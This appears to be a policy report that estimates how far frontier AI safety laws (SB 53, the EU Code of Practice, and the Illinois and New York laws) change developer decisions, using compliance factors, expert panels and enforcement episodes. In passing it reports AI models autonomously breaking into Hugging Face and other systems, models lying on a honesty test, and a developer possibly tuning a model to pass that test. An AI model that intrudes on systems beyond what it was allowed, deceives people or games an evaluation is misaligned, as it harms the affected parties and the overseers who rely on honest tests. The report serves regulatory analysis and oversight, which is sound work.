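The table compares SB 53 with the food safety rule that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Under that rule, a meat or poultry plant lists its hazards, identifies the points in production where it can control them, and sets a limit for each point, such as a cooking temperature. Under both rules, the firm writes its own plan.

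| Question | Meat and poultry plants | Large frontier developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that must change? | Yes. When a plant breaches a limit, it must fix the cause and keep affected food off the market | Only if the developer's framework sets conditions for release or internal use |
| A breach that outsiders can see? | Inspectors can read all the records and take their own samples | Anyone can read the published documents, but the state can't test the model |
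| A standard the firm can edit? | Yes, but inspectors can find the plan inadequate | Yes, if the developer publishes the new version and a justification |
| A named person who answers for it? | A responsible official signs the plan | No individual has to sign |

The food safety rule would get a higher S on every line, even though it is just as management-based. The most important difference is probably the first, that a plant can set its own limit but doesn't decide what happens to the food after a breach.

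The third question needs a broad reading because a firm can change a standard without editing the text, by announcing what the text was supposed to mean. Firms also often edit the text itself, as the study of silent revisions to safety frameworks found. OpenAI says it expects to update the governance framework it published for regulators as capabilities, evaluations and legal requirements develop. That is reasonable for a new technology, but an analyst should assume the text in force in two years will be different.

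On the fourth question, a developer may do more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on how the company allocates responsibility for risk management. For S, the useful details in such a section are whether the person responsible can stop a release and whether anyone outside the company knows who that person is.

### Who hires the auditor

Outside audits are the usual remedy for paper compliance. The best evidence on whether they work comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

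Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, and published it as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For about half of the plants, they changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
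- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The reported readings clustered just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit.

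The plants then reduced their emissions, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. This is the most important result for S, because the emissions rule hadn't changed. Honest reports were enough to make plants do more of what it required. The experiment changed several incentives together, so it can't show which mattered most.

Someone who trusted the old audits would have put compliance at 93% when it was really 41%. An analyst who has only reports from auditors hired by the companies should therefore allow for an error that large, unless there is good reason to think those auditors are more honest.

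AI auditors may have more of a reputation to protect than the firms in Gujarat did. But they will have only about ten sizable potential clients, so losing one would hurt more. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their auditors, as the plants did in Gujarat. The state could fix this fairly easily by assigning the auditors itself and adding their fees to the administrative charges it will bill to developers anyway.

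Under the White House timetable, the accord's signatories must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so they will negotiate the scope of the audits before anybody has settled what the auditors should check. A narrow first contract could easily become the model for later ones.

There may also be too few people who can do third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's policy proposals, argues that these audits depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet.

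Even an honest and competent auditor can only check a company against some standard. Gallagher points out that an auditor who asked whether Anthropic had followed its thin compliance document would probably have to answer yes. She wants an independent body to write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American companies' accounts. Dean Ball, a policy analyst she cites, argues instead that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. Gallagher agrees that officials shouldn't write the technical details, so she and Ball mostly disagree about whether the companies should.

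### OpenAI and its own framework

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and this requirement faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. The dispute was over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, and the first it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project filed a complaint about the safeguards against deception and sabotage that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required at that level.

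OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explained why the company considered the framework's wording ambiguous. Readers could think the safeguards applied to any internal use of a model with High cyber capability, but OpenAI had meant them to apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but admitted that it lacked robust tests for it and was relying on substitutes.

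Critics rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, not alongside it. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

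The episode is mixed evidence about S, because one clause of the framework clearly affected how OpenAI released the model, while the effect of another is in dispute. OpenAI's compliance with the disputed clause depended on an interpretation it published on the day of release and on an ability it couldn't measure well, and nobody outside the company had the job of settling the question beforehand. But OpenAI disclosed the problem itself, and the High rating led it to monitor conversations for dangerous cyber requests, send some of them to a weaker model, and make frequent users of risky features verify their identity.

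The dispute returned after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Some of the models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which seemed to satisfy even OpenAI's narrower reading. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan also reported in a follow-up that month that several experts thought the models had reached "Critical," the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the definition left room for argument, because it requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels." OpenAI did not say whether the models had met the threshold.

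A third allegation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), it then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

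Here the paperwork seems to be missing, but much of the practice exists. OpenAI evaluated the models under the older framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. A safeguard can therefore exist without the document, and an analyst who counted only tiers would set S too low. The exception is loss of control, which the older framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Its first page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53. A developer may therefore have a legal reason to keep its published promises even where SB 53's penalties are trivial, which would raise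 S. But the risk of such a lawsuit also gives its lawyers a reason to make future promises vaguer.

### What developers write about the AI Act

Most developers who upload to Hugging Face are far smaller than OpenAI. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages where owners describe their uploads. They collected the cards in September 2026, about a month after the EU gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Only 1,394 cards (0.033%) contained anything relevant about the AI Act.

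Two people classified each of these cards and put 1,128 of them, or 81%, in a category for statements about compliance and responsibility. (The paper gives 1,129 in one place, but its figures for models, datasets and applications add up to 1,128.) The statements are usually a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners declare that their model complies, and others tell users that they are responsible for following the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements focus on who is responsible and say little about how anyone complies.

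The study shows that compliance statements in model cards are almost worthless as evidence of changed practice, so an analyst should treat a card that has one about the same as a card that doesn't. The 0.033% isn't a compliance rate, because most people who upload to Hugging Face have no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models, and a provider can publish everything the law requires without naming the law. The 81% doesn't mean that S is 0.19, since a company that writes one sentence about compliance may have done a lot of work that it doesn't describe.

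The study's most useful evidence for S is a single comment in the discussion pages. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, wrote that they had retired both models partly to prepare for the AI Act's requirements. Retiring a model is a decision that anyone can check. The discussions also show the limits of relying on the public to police compliance. One user started ten of the 15 discussions that reported possible violations, and other users reported that person as spam in three of those ten.

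### Putting a number on S

The most direct way to estimate S is to list occasions when a developer's framework seemed to require something and check whether the developer's decision changed. The table does this for six episodes from 2025 and 2026. The details on xAI and Google come from Gallagher. MASK is a test of how often a model lies.

| Episode | What the framework required | What the developer did | Did the framework change a decision? |
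|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | No release if the model lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | Released it at 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a coding model | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 Thinking | The same | Released it at 49% | Unclear |
| Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think update | New evaluations after a material gain in performance | Relied on those of an earlier model, then said it had done more | Unclear |
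| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards against misuse | Added them | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards against deception and sabotage | Said they didn't apply | Unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | A published risk tier for each danger | Published none | No |

One answer is yes, two are no and three are unclear, so the share of successes could be anywhere from 1/6 (0.17) to 4/6 (0.67), depending on how many of the unclear cases were successes. Some cases stay unclear because the same result can have different causes. With the 49% score, xAI may have made the model more honest in order to release it, which is the purpose of a threshold, or it may have tuned the model to the test.

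This range is still too narrow. A watchdog that looks for broken promises found most of these episodes, so successes are probably underrepresented. Both xAI releases happened before SB 53 took effect. The one clear success followed from a framework that OpenAI had adopted voluntarily, so it probably belongs in the baseline and is weak evidence of the law's effect. Six cases are also very few. If four of ten randomly chosen cases had changed a decision, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 0.12 to 0.74. With 40 successes in 100 cases, it would run from 0.30 to 0.50, but there may not be 100 such cases for years.

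For SB 53's duty to follow a framework, an S of 0.2 to 0.6 seems reasonable. The upper end allows for Bennear's evidence that planning rules can change practice, and the lower end for SB 53's weak results on the four questions. In the invented testing rule from the start of this report, C × G × U was 0.16, so this range would give a behavioral effect of 3% to 10% of releases. Further work on coverage or the baseline wouldn't narrow that range much.

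S also depends on which conduct is of concern. If a rule requires only publication, S can be high for disclosure and close to zero for holding back dangerous models.

Better evidence will have to come from inside the companies. The California lawsuit might produce some, because the state could obtain internal messages showing whether anyone at OpenAI consulted its safety policies before deciding to run the tests, though a settlement could keep those records private. The Illinois audits should provide a more regular source from 2028, but only if auditors record both whether a developer had a framework and which decisions it changed.

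## Combining the evidence: three frontier AI duties worked through

To turn this evidence into an estimate, an analyst needs a low, a middle and a high value for each factor: coverage (C), the gap (G), induced compliance (U) and substance (S). A useful convention is to leave a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is below the low value and a one-in-ten chance that it is above the high one. Most people are bad at producing such ranges from scratch, so it is better to start from a reference class, adjust for known differences, and then ask several experts.

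### From a past rule to a range

A reasonable starting estimate of U for the duty in the EU's Code of Practice to have outsiders evaluate a model before release is 30%, or odds of 0.43. New York City's hiring law also makes companies bring in an outsider, and few would have done so without it. Its compliance rate was between 10% and 52%, depending on how many employers it covered.

Three differences matter. The EU's maximum fine is far larger than New York's, so the analyst doubles the odds. The AI Office has already sent formal requests for information, which justifies multiplying by 1.5. The Code excuses a developer that can't find a qualified assessor, which justifies multiplying by 0.8:

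0.43 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.03

Odds of 1.03 correspond to a probability of 51%. Less generous multipliers (1.2, 1 and 0.8) give 29%, and more generous ones (3, 2 and 0.9) give 70%. Rounded, the low, central and high estimates of U are therefore 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

The Table of Eleven, the Dutch checklist of reasons why people obey rules, helps an analyst find the differences that justify a multiplier. The scores below apply it to three duties, on a scale from −2 (toward violation) to +2 (toward compliance). These scores, and all the ranges later in this section, are the author's judgments. A reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

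| Factor | Follow a safety framework (SB 53) | External evaluation (EU Code) | Report serious incidents (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the rule | +1 | +1 | −1, unclear definitions |
| Costs and benefits | −2, may delay a launch | −1 | −1, a report invites questions |
| Acceptance | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Respect for authority | +1 | 0, trade dispute | 0 |
| Informal control | +1, watchdogs compare texts | +1, customers ask | 0 |
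| Risk of a report | +1 | 0 | +1, victims may notice |
| Risk of inspection | −1, no power to test models | +1 | 0 |
| Risk of detection | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Selectivity | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Risk of a sanction | −1 | −1 | −2, the duty may not apply |
| Severity | −1 | +2 | −1 in California, +2 in the EU |

The framework duty scores well on the spontaneous factors, except the one that matters most to a company about to launch a product. California also has weak means of finding out whether a developer followed its plan, so U should be lower for this duty than for external evaluation. The low sanctions score for incident reporting comes mostly from doubt about coverage. That doubt belongs in C, and lowering U for it as well would count it twice.

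### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Several experts should now give their own ranges separately, before any discussion, because people in a meeting tend to shift their estimates toward the first number they hear. The best-documented way to combine their answers is the mathematician Roger Cooke's Classical Model. Each expert answers target questions about what the analyst wants to estimate, such as the value of U. They also answer calibration questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the expert doesn't. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study, gives eight to fifteen as the typical number of calibration questions. Its facilitators interviewed experts one at a time by phone or Skype and took each through a practice example.

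The analyst then scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's ranges are given the true answers. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the truth falls outside four of them. If the ranges were as good as the expert believed, four or more misses would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the expert scores badly. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges, because otherwise an expert could score well by answering "somewhere between 0 and 1" every time. The analyst multiplies the two scores to set the expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts below a cutoff for accuracy.

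Results from past expert panels are a reason to be wary of experts whose accuracy hasn't been tested. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts passed the usual 5% test of statistical accuracy, though most panels had at least one who did. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies when the weights were set using some calibration questions and tested on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, had found the same in 26 of the first 33 studies.

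These counts come from the method's own developers and make its advantage look larger than it is. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted answers were a little less accurate statistically than the equally weighted ones (an average score of 0.43 against 0.54). They did better overall because their ranges were much narrower. Earlier tests by other researchers had mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. All the tests rely on calibration questions because researchers rarely learn the true answers to the target questions.

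Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges is a common but mistaken way to combine their answers. Suppose one expert thinks U is between 0.1 and 0.3 and another thinks it is between 0.6 and 0.8. Averaging the endpoints gives 0.35 to 0.55, a range that neither expert believes. Averaging the distributions keeps both views, with half the probability in each range. Colson and Cooke report that averaging endpoints produced statistically unacceptable answers in 18 of the 33 studies.

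For frontier AI, the hard part is finding calibration questions. Experts on AI policy probably already know how many employers posted audits in New York, so the questions should have answers that nobody knows yet. Examples are how many of the six companies that signed the White House accord will have hired an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and how many incidents California's first annual summary will list. An analyst can collect the experts' answers now and score them as the facts come in. A team that can't wait should weight the experts equally.

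### Whether experts overestimate what works

People who study interventions tend to overestimate their effects. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared the forecasts of 640 behavioral scientists with crude rules. In one comparison, 237 of them predicted the results of nudges, small prompts such as reworded letters, in trials run by American government and other units. On average, they expected the nudges to raise the share of people doing the desired thing by 4.98 percentage points, but the actual figure was 1.61. Predicting zero for every nudge would have been more accurate. The most experienced forecasters also overestimated the effect, by 2.2 points.

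Nudges carry no fines, so it would be wrong to divide every expert's estimate of U by three. California's opt-out links show that a legal duty can achieve nearly full compliance when it is cheap and visible. But for a weakly enforced duty, experts should start by assuming that little will change and have to justify any higher estimate. Anyone who drafted the rule or campaigned for it should probably not be on the panel.

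In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026), 127 economists predicted the results of an education policy experiment far more accurately than 6,200 German households did. Experts are better at ranking policies than at estimating the size of their effects, particularly in groups. In Otis's *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, which uses forecasts by 863 academics, 65% of individuals picked the more effective of two policies. The average forecast of 30 experts picked it 86% of the time, and ten experts were enough for most of that gain. A panel is therefore more useful for choosing between two drafts of a rule than for estimating how much either would change what developers do.

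### Forecasting questions

Some inputs to an estimate are events that may happen by a certain date. An analyst can turn these into forecasting questions, which need a deadline and a public source that settles the answer. "Will the European Commission announce formal proceedings against a provider of a general-purpose model by June 30, 2027?" meets both requirements, while "Will the AI Office enforce the Code seriously?" meets neither. The answer to the Commission question affects U, since developers will learn a lot from the first case.

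The best evidence on accuracy comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subject and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have since resolved. The two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, but the whole group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

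Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The analyst should therefore trust a panel's forecasts of what regulators will do next year more than its forecasts of how many models will cross a compute threshold, and should raise the upper end of the range for any forecast that depends on AI capabilities.

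AI systems can now supply such forecasts cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions. The superforecaster baseline is extrapolated from forecasts made in 2024, but the result still justifies asking such a system fifty enforcement questions a month, more than any human panel would answer.

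### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a better way to find loopholes. One person plays the developer's general counsel, with the text of the rule in hand. Others play the head of product, who has a launch date to meet, and an official at the regulator. The organizer gives them a situation and lets them argue until the players representing the company decide what it would do.

Role-play has a good record of forecasting decisions in conflicts. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) tested it on eight real ones. Students who acted out the conflicts got the real decision in 62% of 105 attempts, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for students who used only their judgment. Each conflict had a small number of parties who reacted to one another, as ten developers and a regulator would. But reading a statute for a client is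 a different task, which the study didn't test.

Suppose ten separate groups receive the facts of the Hugging Face breach and SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident, and seven decide that the company shouldn't report. With so few groups, the true share of groups that would decide this could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The groups' arguments are more useful than the count, because real lawyers will find an exception that the lawyers in seven of ten groups used. Real executives also stand to lose money from a delayed launch and the participants don't, so the exercise will probably make developers look a little more cautious than they are.

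### Simulation

An agent-based simulation contains many artificial firms or people, each with its own circumstances and rules for deciding what to do. The analyst changes one condition, such as the number of inspectors, and sees how compliance across the population responds. *Simulating compliance behaviour for effective inspection strategies using agent based modelling* (van Asselt, Osinga and Bremmers, 2016) uses the Table of Eleven to simulate Dutch pig farmers who must follow rules on antibiotics. The researchers tested how compliance responded to farmers' acceptance of the law, influence between farmers, and the number of inspectors.

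They call the model a first attempt and say it may need economic factors to reflect real situations more closely. Those factors would account for most of what frontier developers do. The output also depends on the values the modeler puts in, so the model can help an inspectorate compare strategies but doesn't provide an independent forecast. Newer models such as *Law in Silico* (2025) replace the fixed decision rules with language models, which play the citizens, legislature, courts and enforcers. This makes the agents' reasoning richer but the results harder to explain. With only ten developers to represent, mistakes about individual firms won't average out as they could in a large population, and a tabletop exercise is cheaper.

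### Publishing and following a safety framework

The first estimate covers every decision in 2027 to release a frontier model or put one into extensive internal use. The effect is the share of those decisions that change because SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and follow it.

The publishing half of the duty adds almost nothing to what developers already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Nearly all the effect must therefore come from developers keeping promises they would otherwise have broken.

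| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | The law reaches the largest American developers, including their internal use, but exempts start-ups with low revenue and models below 10^26 operations |
| G | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Developers loosen a third or more of their commitments at the next revision, but may go on doing what they had promised |
| U | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | After the GDPR, websites closed at most 29% of their gap on trackers and soon slipped back. A lawsuit over broken promises is a bigger threat than a $1 million fine |
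| S | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | SB 53 does badly on the four questions about paper compliance, though planning rules have sometimes changed practice |

Multiplying the middle values gives

0.75 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.018

or 1.8% of decisions. Someone who reported only this figure would hide almost everything the analyst knows about its reliability. Multiplying the four low values gives 0.1% and the four high values 13%, which errs the other way, because all four factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

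A standard shortcut lies between the two. It gives the low value of each factor a 30% chance, the middle value 40% and the high value 30%. Four factors with three values each make 81 combinations. For each combination, multiplying the values gives the effect, and multiplying their chances gives the probability. This takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The average effect is 2.3%, with a tenth percentile of 0.4% and a ninetieth of 5.4%, so the rule would probably change between one decision in 250 and one in 20.

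To find which factor contributes most to the spread, the analyst moves each one from its low to its high value while keeping the others at their middle values. C changes the effect by a factor of 1.5, S by 3, G by 4 and U by 6. A week spent finding out whether developers fear a lawsuit over their frameworks would therefore narrow the estimate more than a week spent on the law's definitions.

### When the factors move together

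Those percentiles assume that the factors are independent, which is rarely true. If developers are careless, G will be high and U will be low. If the highest G always came with the lowest U, and the lowest G with the highest U, the average effect would drop from 2.3% to 1.6%. The range would shrink to between 0.7% and 2.7%, because the two largest uncertainties would mostly cancel.

If all four factors rise and fall together, perhaps because some experts are optimistic about regulation and others pessimistic, the average doubles to 4.6% and the range becomes 0.1% to 13%. The ranges for the four factors are the same in both versions.

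Real links lie between these extremes. A first serious enforcement case would probably raise both U and S, since developers who fear the regulator also have more reason to act on their own tests. Cheaper compliance software would raise U and lower S. The analyst should decide which pairs are linked, and in which direction, before calculating anything. The simplest way to learn this from experts is to ask them for U twice, first supposing that G turns out to be high and then that it turns out to be low.

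### External evaluation before release

The second duty comes from the EU's Code. The conduct of concern is the first public release of each frontier model. The effect is the share of these releases where the Code leads to an independent evaluation beforehand and that evaluation influences what the developer does.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Most leading developers have signed, but in January 2026 Meta and the Chinese companies had not, and some models may launch outside the EU |
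| G | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | The White House accord promises an external auditor or evaluator, with a 50% to 80% chance of being kept, and an auditor of company controls may never test a model |
| U | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | New York's hiring audits, adjusted as above |
| S | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | The developer normally picks and pays the evaluator, and acting on a bad result may mean delaying the launch |

The middle values multiply to 5.6%. The average of the 81 combinations is also 5.6%, because each range is symmetrical, but the median is 4.2%. There is about an 80% probability that the effect is between 1.7% and 12%. If developers release 40 frontier models in a year, that range corresponds to about one to five releases.

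G and S contribute equally to the spread, each changing the effect by a factor of three, but G is easier to learn more about. Within a few months it will be public whether the accord's signatories hired evaluators and what those evaluators do, which will narrow G considerably. Narrowing S would require finding out what happened inside a company after an evaluator reported bad results.

The overlap with the accord makes this estimate fragile. If the accord collapsed, G would move toward its high value, and the average effect would rise to 8.4% even if the Code stayed the same.

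### Reporting serious incidents

The third duty addresses a developer's failure to tell the government promptly when its models break into other people's systems. Companies have disclosed about eleven such break-ins from 2026. C depends here on how the law is interpreted, so it is better to estimate the other three factors first.

In the baseline, G is probably 0.4 to 0.8, with a middle estimate of 0.6. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but not the RubyGems one. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the break-in at the Australian health portal. Even when it reported the Hugging Face breach, it may have had a duty to do so.

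The values for U are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A report takes little effort to write, and under the Code it is no admission of wrongdoing, but the regulator learns from it where to look. The values for S are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, higher than before, because the conduct of concern is disclosure itself. S could fall mainly because a developer files a nearly empty report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California requires little more than the date, a brief account of what happened, the reason the law covers it, and whether the model was in internal use. SB 53 gives the state's emergency services office no power to demand a follow-up.

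Together these three factors average 0.21, with a range of 0.10 to 0.36. The effect is that figure multiplied by C:

| Law and reading | Chance of this reading | C | Average effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, literal definition of a serious incident | 30% | 0 | 0 | None |
| EU, Commission's definition, at least one model on the market | 50% | 0.36 | 7.6% | 3.6% to 13% |
| EU, Commission's definition, internal models included | 20% | 1 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
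| California, present definition | Not estimated | 0.05 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The three EU readings average 8%, or about one of the eleven cases, but there is a 30% chance that the duty does nothing. California's figure amounts to a tenth of a case. All of the spread in the EU estimate comes from C, and one sentence in amended Commission guidelines would reduce it more than any amount of expert opinion about developers.

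EU regulators could use a provision of the AI Act to share information from incident reports with American regulators, so California may learn of some breaches that its own law doesn't cover.

### Changing one feature of the rule

An analyst can test an amendment by changing the factors it would affect. Suppose California required developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by any of their models, released or internal, whether or not anyone was hurt. C would rise from 0.05 to perhaps 0.9, and the effect would rise from 1% to 19%. Developers would have more to report, so U might fall from 0.5 to 0.4, but the effect would still be 15%.

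Larger fines would do far less for this duty. Even if a turnover-based fine raised U to 1, so that developers reported every covered incident to the state, the effect under the present definition would be only 2.1%.

The choice is harder for the framework duty, whose C is already high. The next table uses the average value of each factor and keeps C at 0.75.

| Version of the framework duty | G | U | S | Effect |
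|---|---|---|---|---|
| As enacted | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 2.3% |
| Fine of up to 3% of turnover | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.5% |
| The same fine, and developers respond by writing vaguer frameworks | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.3% |
| The state sets minimum conditions for release | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 4.5% |
| Minimum conditions and the larger fine | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 7.2% |

A fine based on turnover could raise the maximum for the largest developers several hundredfold, but developers write their own frameworks. If a larger fine leads their lawyers to promise less, G shrinks and the gain disappears. Minimum conditions would widen the gap and make compliance more expensive, so U falls, but the rule would then require a specific decision to change. The two amendments together add more than the sum of their separate gains because the fine would then penalize failure to make that change.

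The Institute for Law & AI suggests a cheaper change, which is to give incident reports a safe harbor like the one in aviation, where those who report are protected from sanctions. If that raised U from 0.5 to 0.7, the average EU effect would rise from 8% to about 11%. The safe harbor would also weaken the deterrent against having incidents, which this estimate does not include.

### Checking the estimate

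The overall effect is usually too small to observe directly. If the SB 53 estimate is right and developers make 40 release or internal-use decisions in 2027, about one will change, and there is a 39% chance that none will, so a year without a visible change would prove little. It is better to write down a dated prediction for each factor and check those predictions.

The compliance rate, 1 − G × (1 − U), gives one such prediction. For external evaluation, the middle values give 0.8, so the prediction is that about four in five of the models the Code covers will have an outside evaluation before release. The plan below starts on January 1, 2027.

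| When | What to check | Expected if the ranges are right | Reason to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | California's first annual summary of incident reports | Two reports or fewer | Five or more: raise C |
| 3 months | Published safety documents for models from Code signatories | About four in five name an evaluator who worked before release | Under half: lower U or raise G |
| 6 months | Framework revisions since January, compared line by line | Developers loosen 30% to 45% of existing commitments | Under 20%: the law may be holding practice in place, so raise U |
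| 6 months | Formal proceedings by the AI Office | At least one provider faces them | None: lower U for external evaluation |
| 12 months | Releases that a developer delayed or altered after an outside evaluation | One or two that outsiders can see | Five or more: raise S |
| 12 months | Penalties under SB 53 | None | Any: raise U for every duty in the law |

The analyst should give each expectation a probability and score it afterward, for example by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. After two or three rules, the scores will show whose ranges deserve more weight next time.

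Some of the most useful evidence won't be public. SB 53 doesn't authorize California to share the summaries that large developers send it about the risks of using their models internally. An analyst outside government can only learn whether the summaries arrive, and only if the state is willing to say.

### Using the states' different start dates

The New York and Illinois laws start a year after California's, and Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year after that (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Researchers used the same kind of staggered adoption to study data-breach notification.

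That design needs different firms in different states, or at least firms that behave differently from one state to the next. But the same few frontier developers cross the thresholds in all three states, and each publishes one framework and releases one model for the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard. If they all adjusted to California's law in 2026, nothing would change when New York's law began. A naive comparison would then show no effect from New York's law, but it would be measuring only what a second, nearly identical law adds.

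January 2027 is also a bad month for a comparison. The White House accord's deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards both fall within a month of when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. An analyst who saw developers' practices improve that winter couldn't tell which measure was responsible.

The differences between the laws are more promising as evidence than their dates. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, so if developers start reporting within 72 hours from January 2027, the newer laws are the likely reason. But there may be too few reportable incidents to measure a change. The Illinois audit is the best opportunity, because no other state requires one. An analyst could score each developer every six months from now, both on topics the audit will cover and on topics it won't, and see whether the audited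 topics improve more around January 2028. This compares topics within each developer, so it works even though the same firms are covered everywhere. Developers may prepare early, so the first scores should date from before they start hiring auditors.
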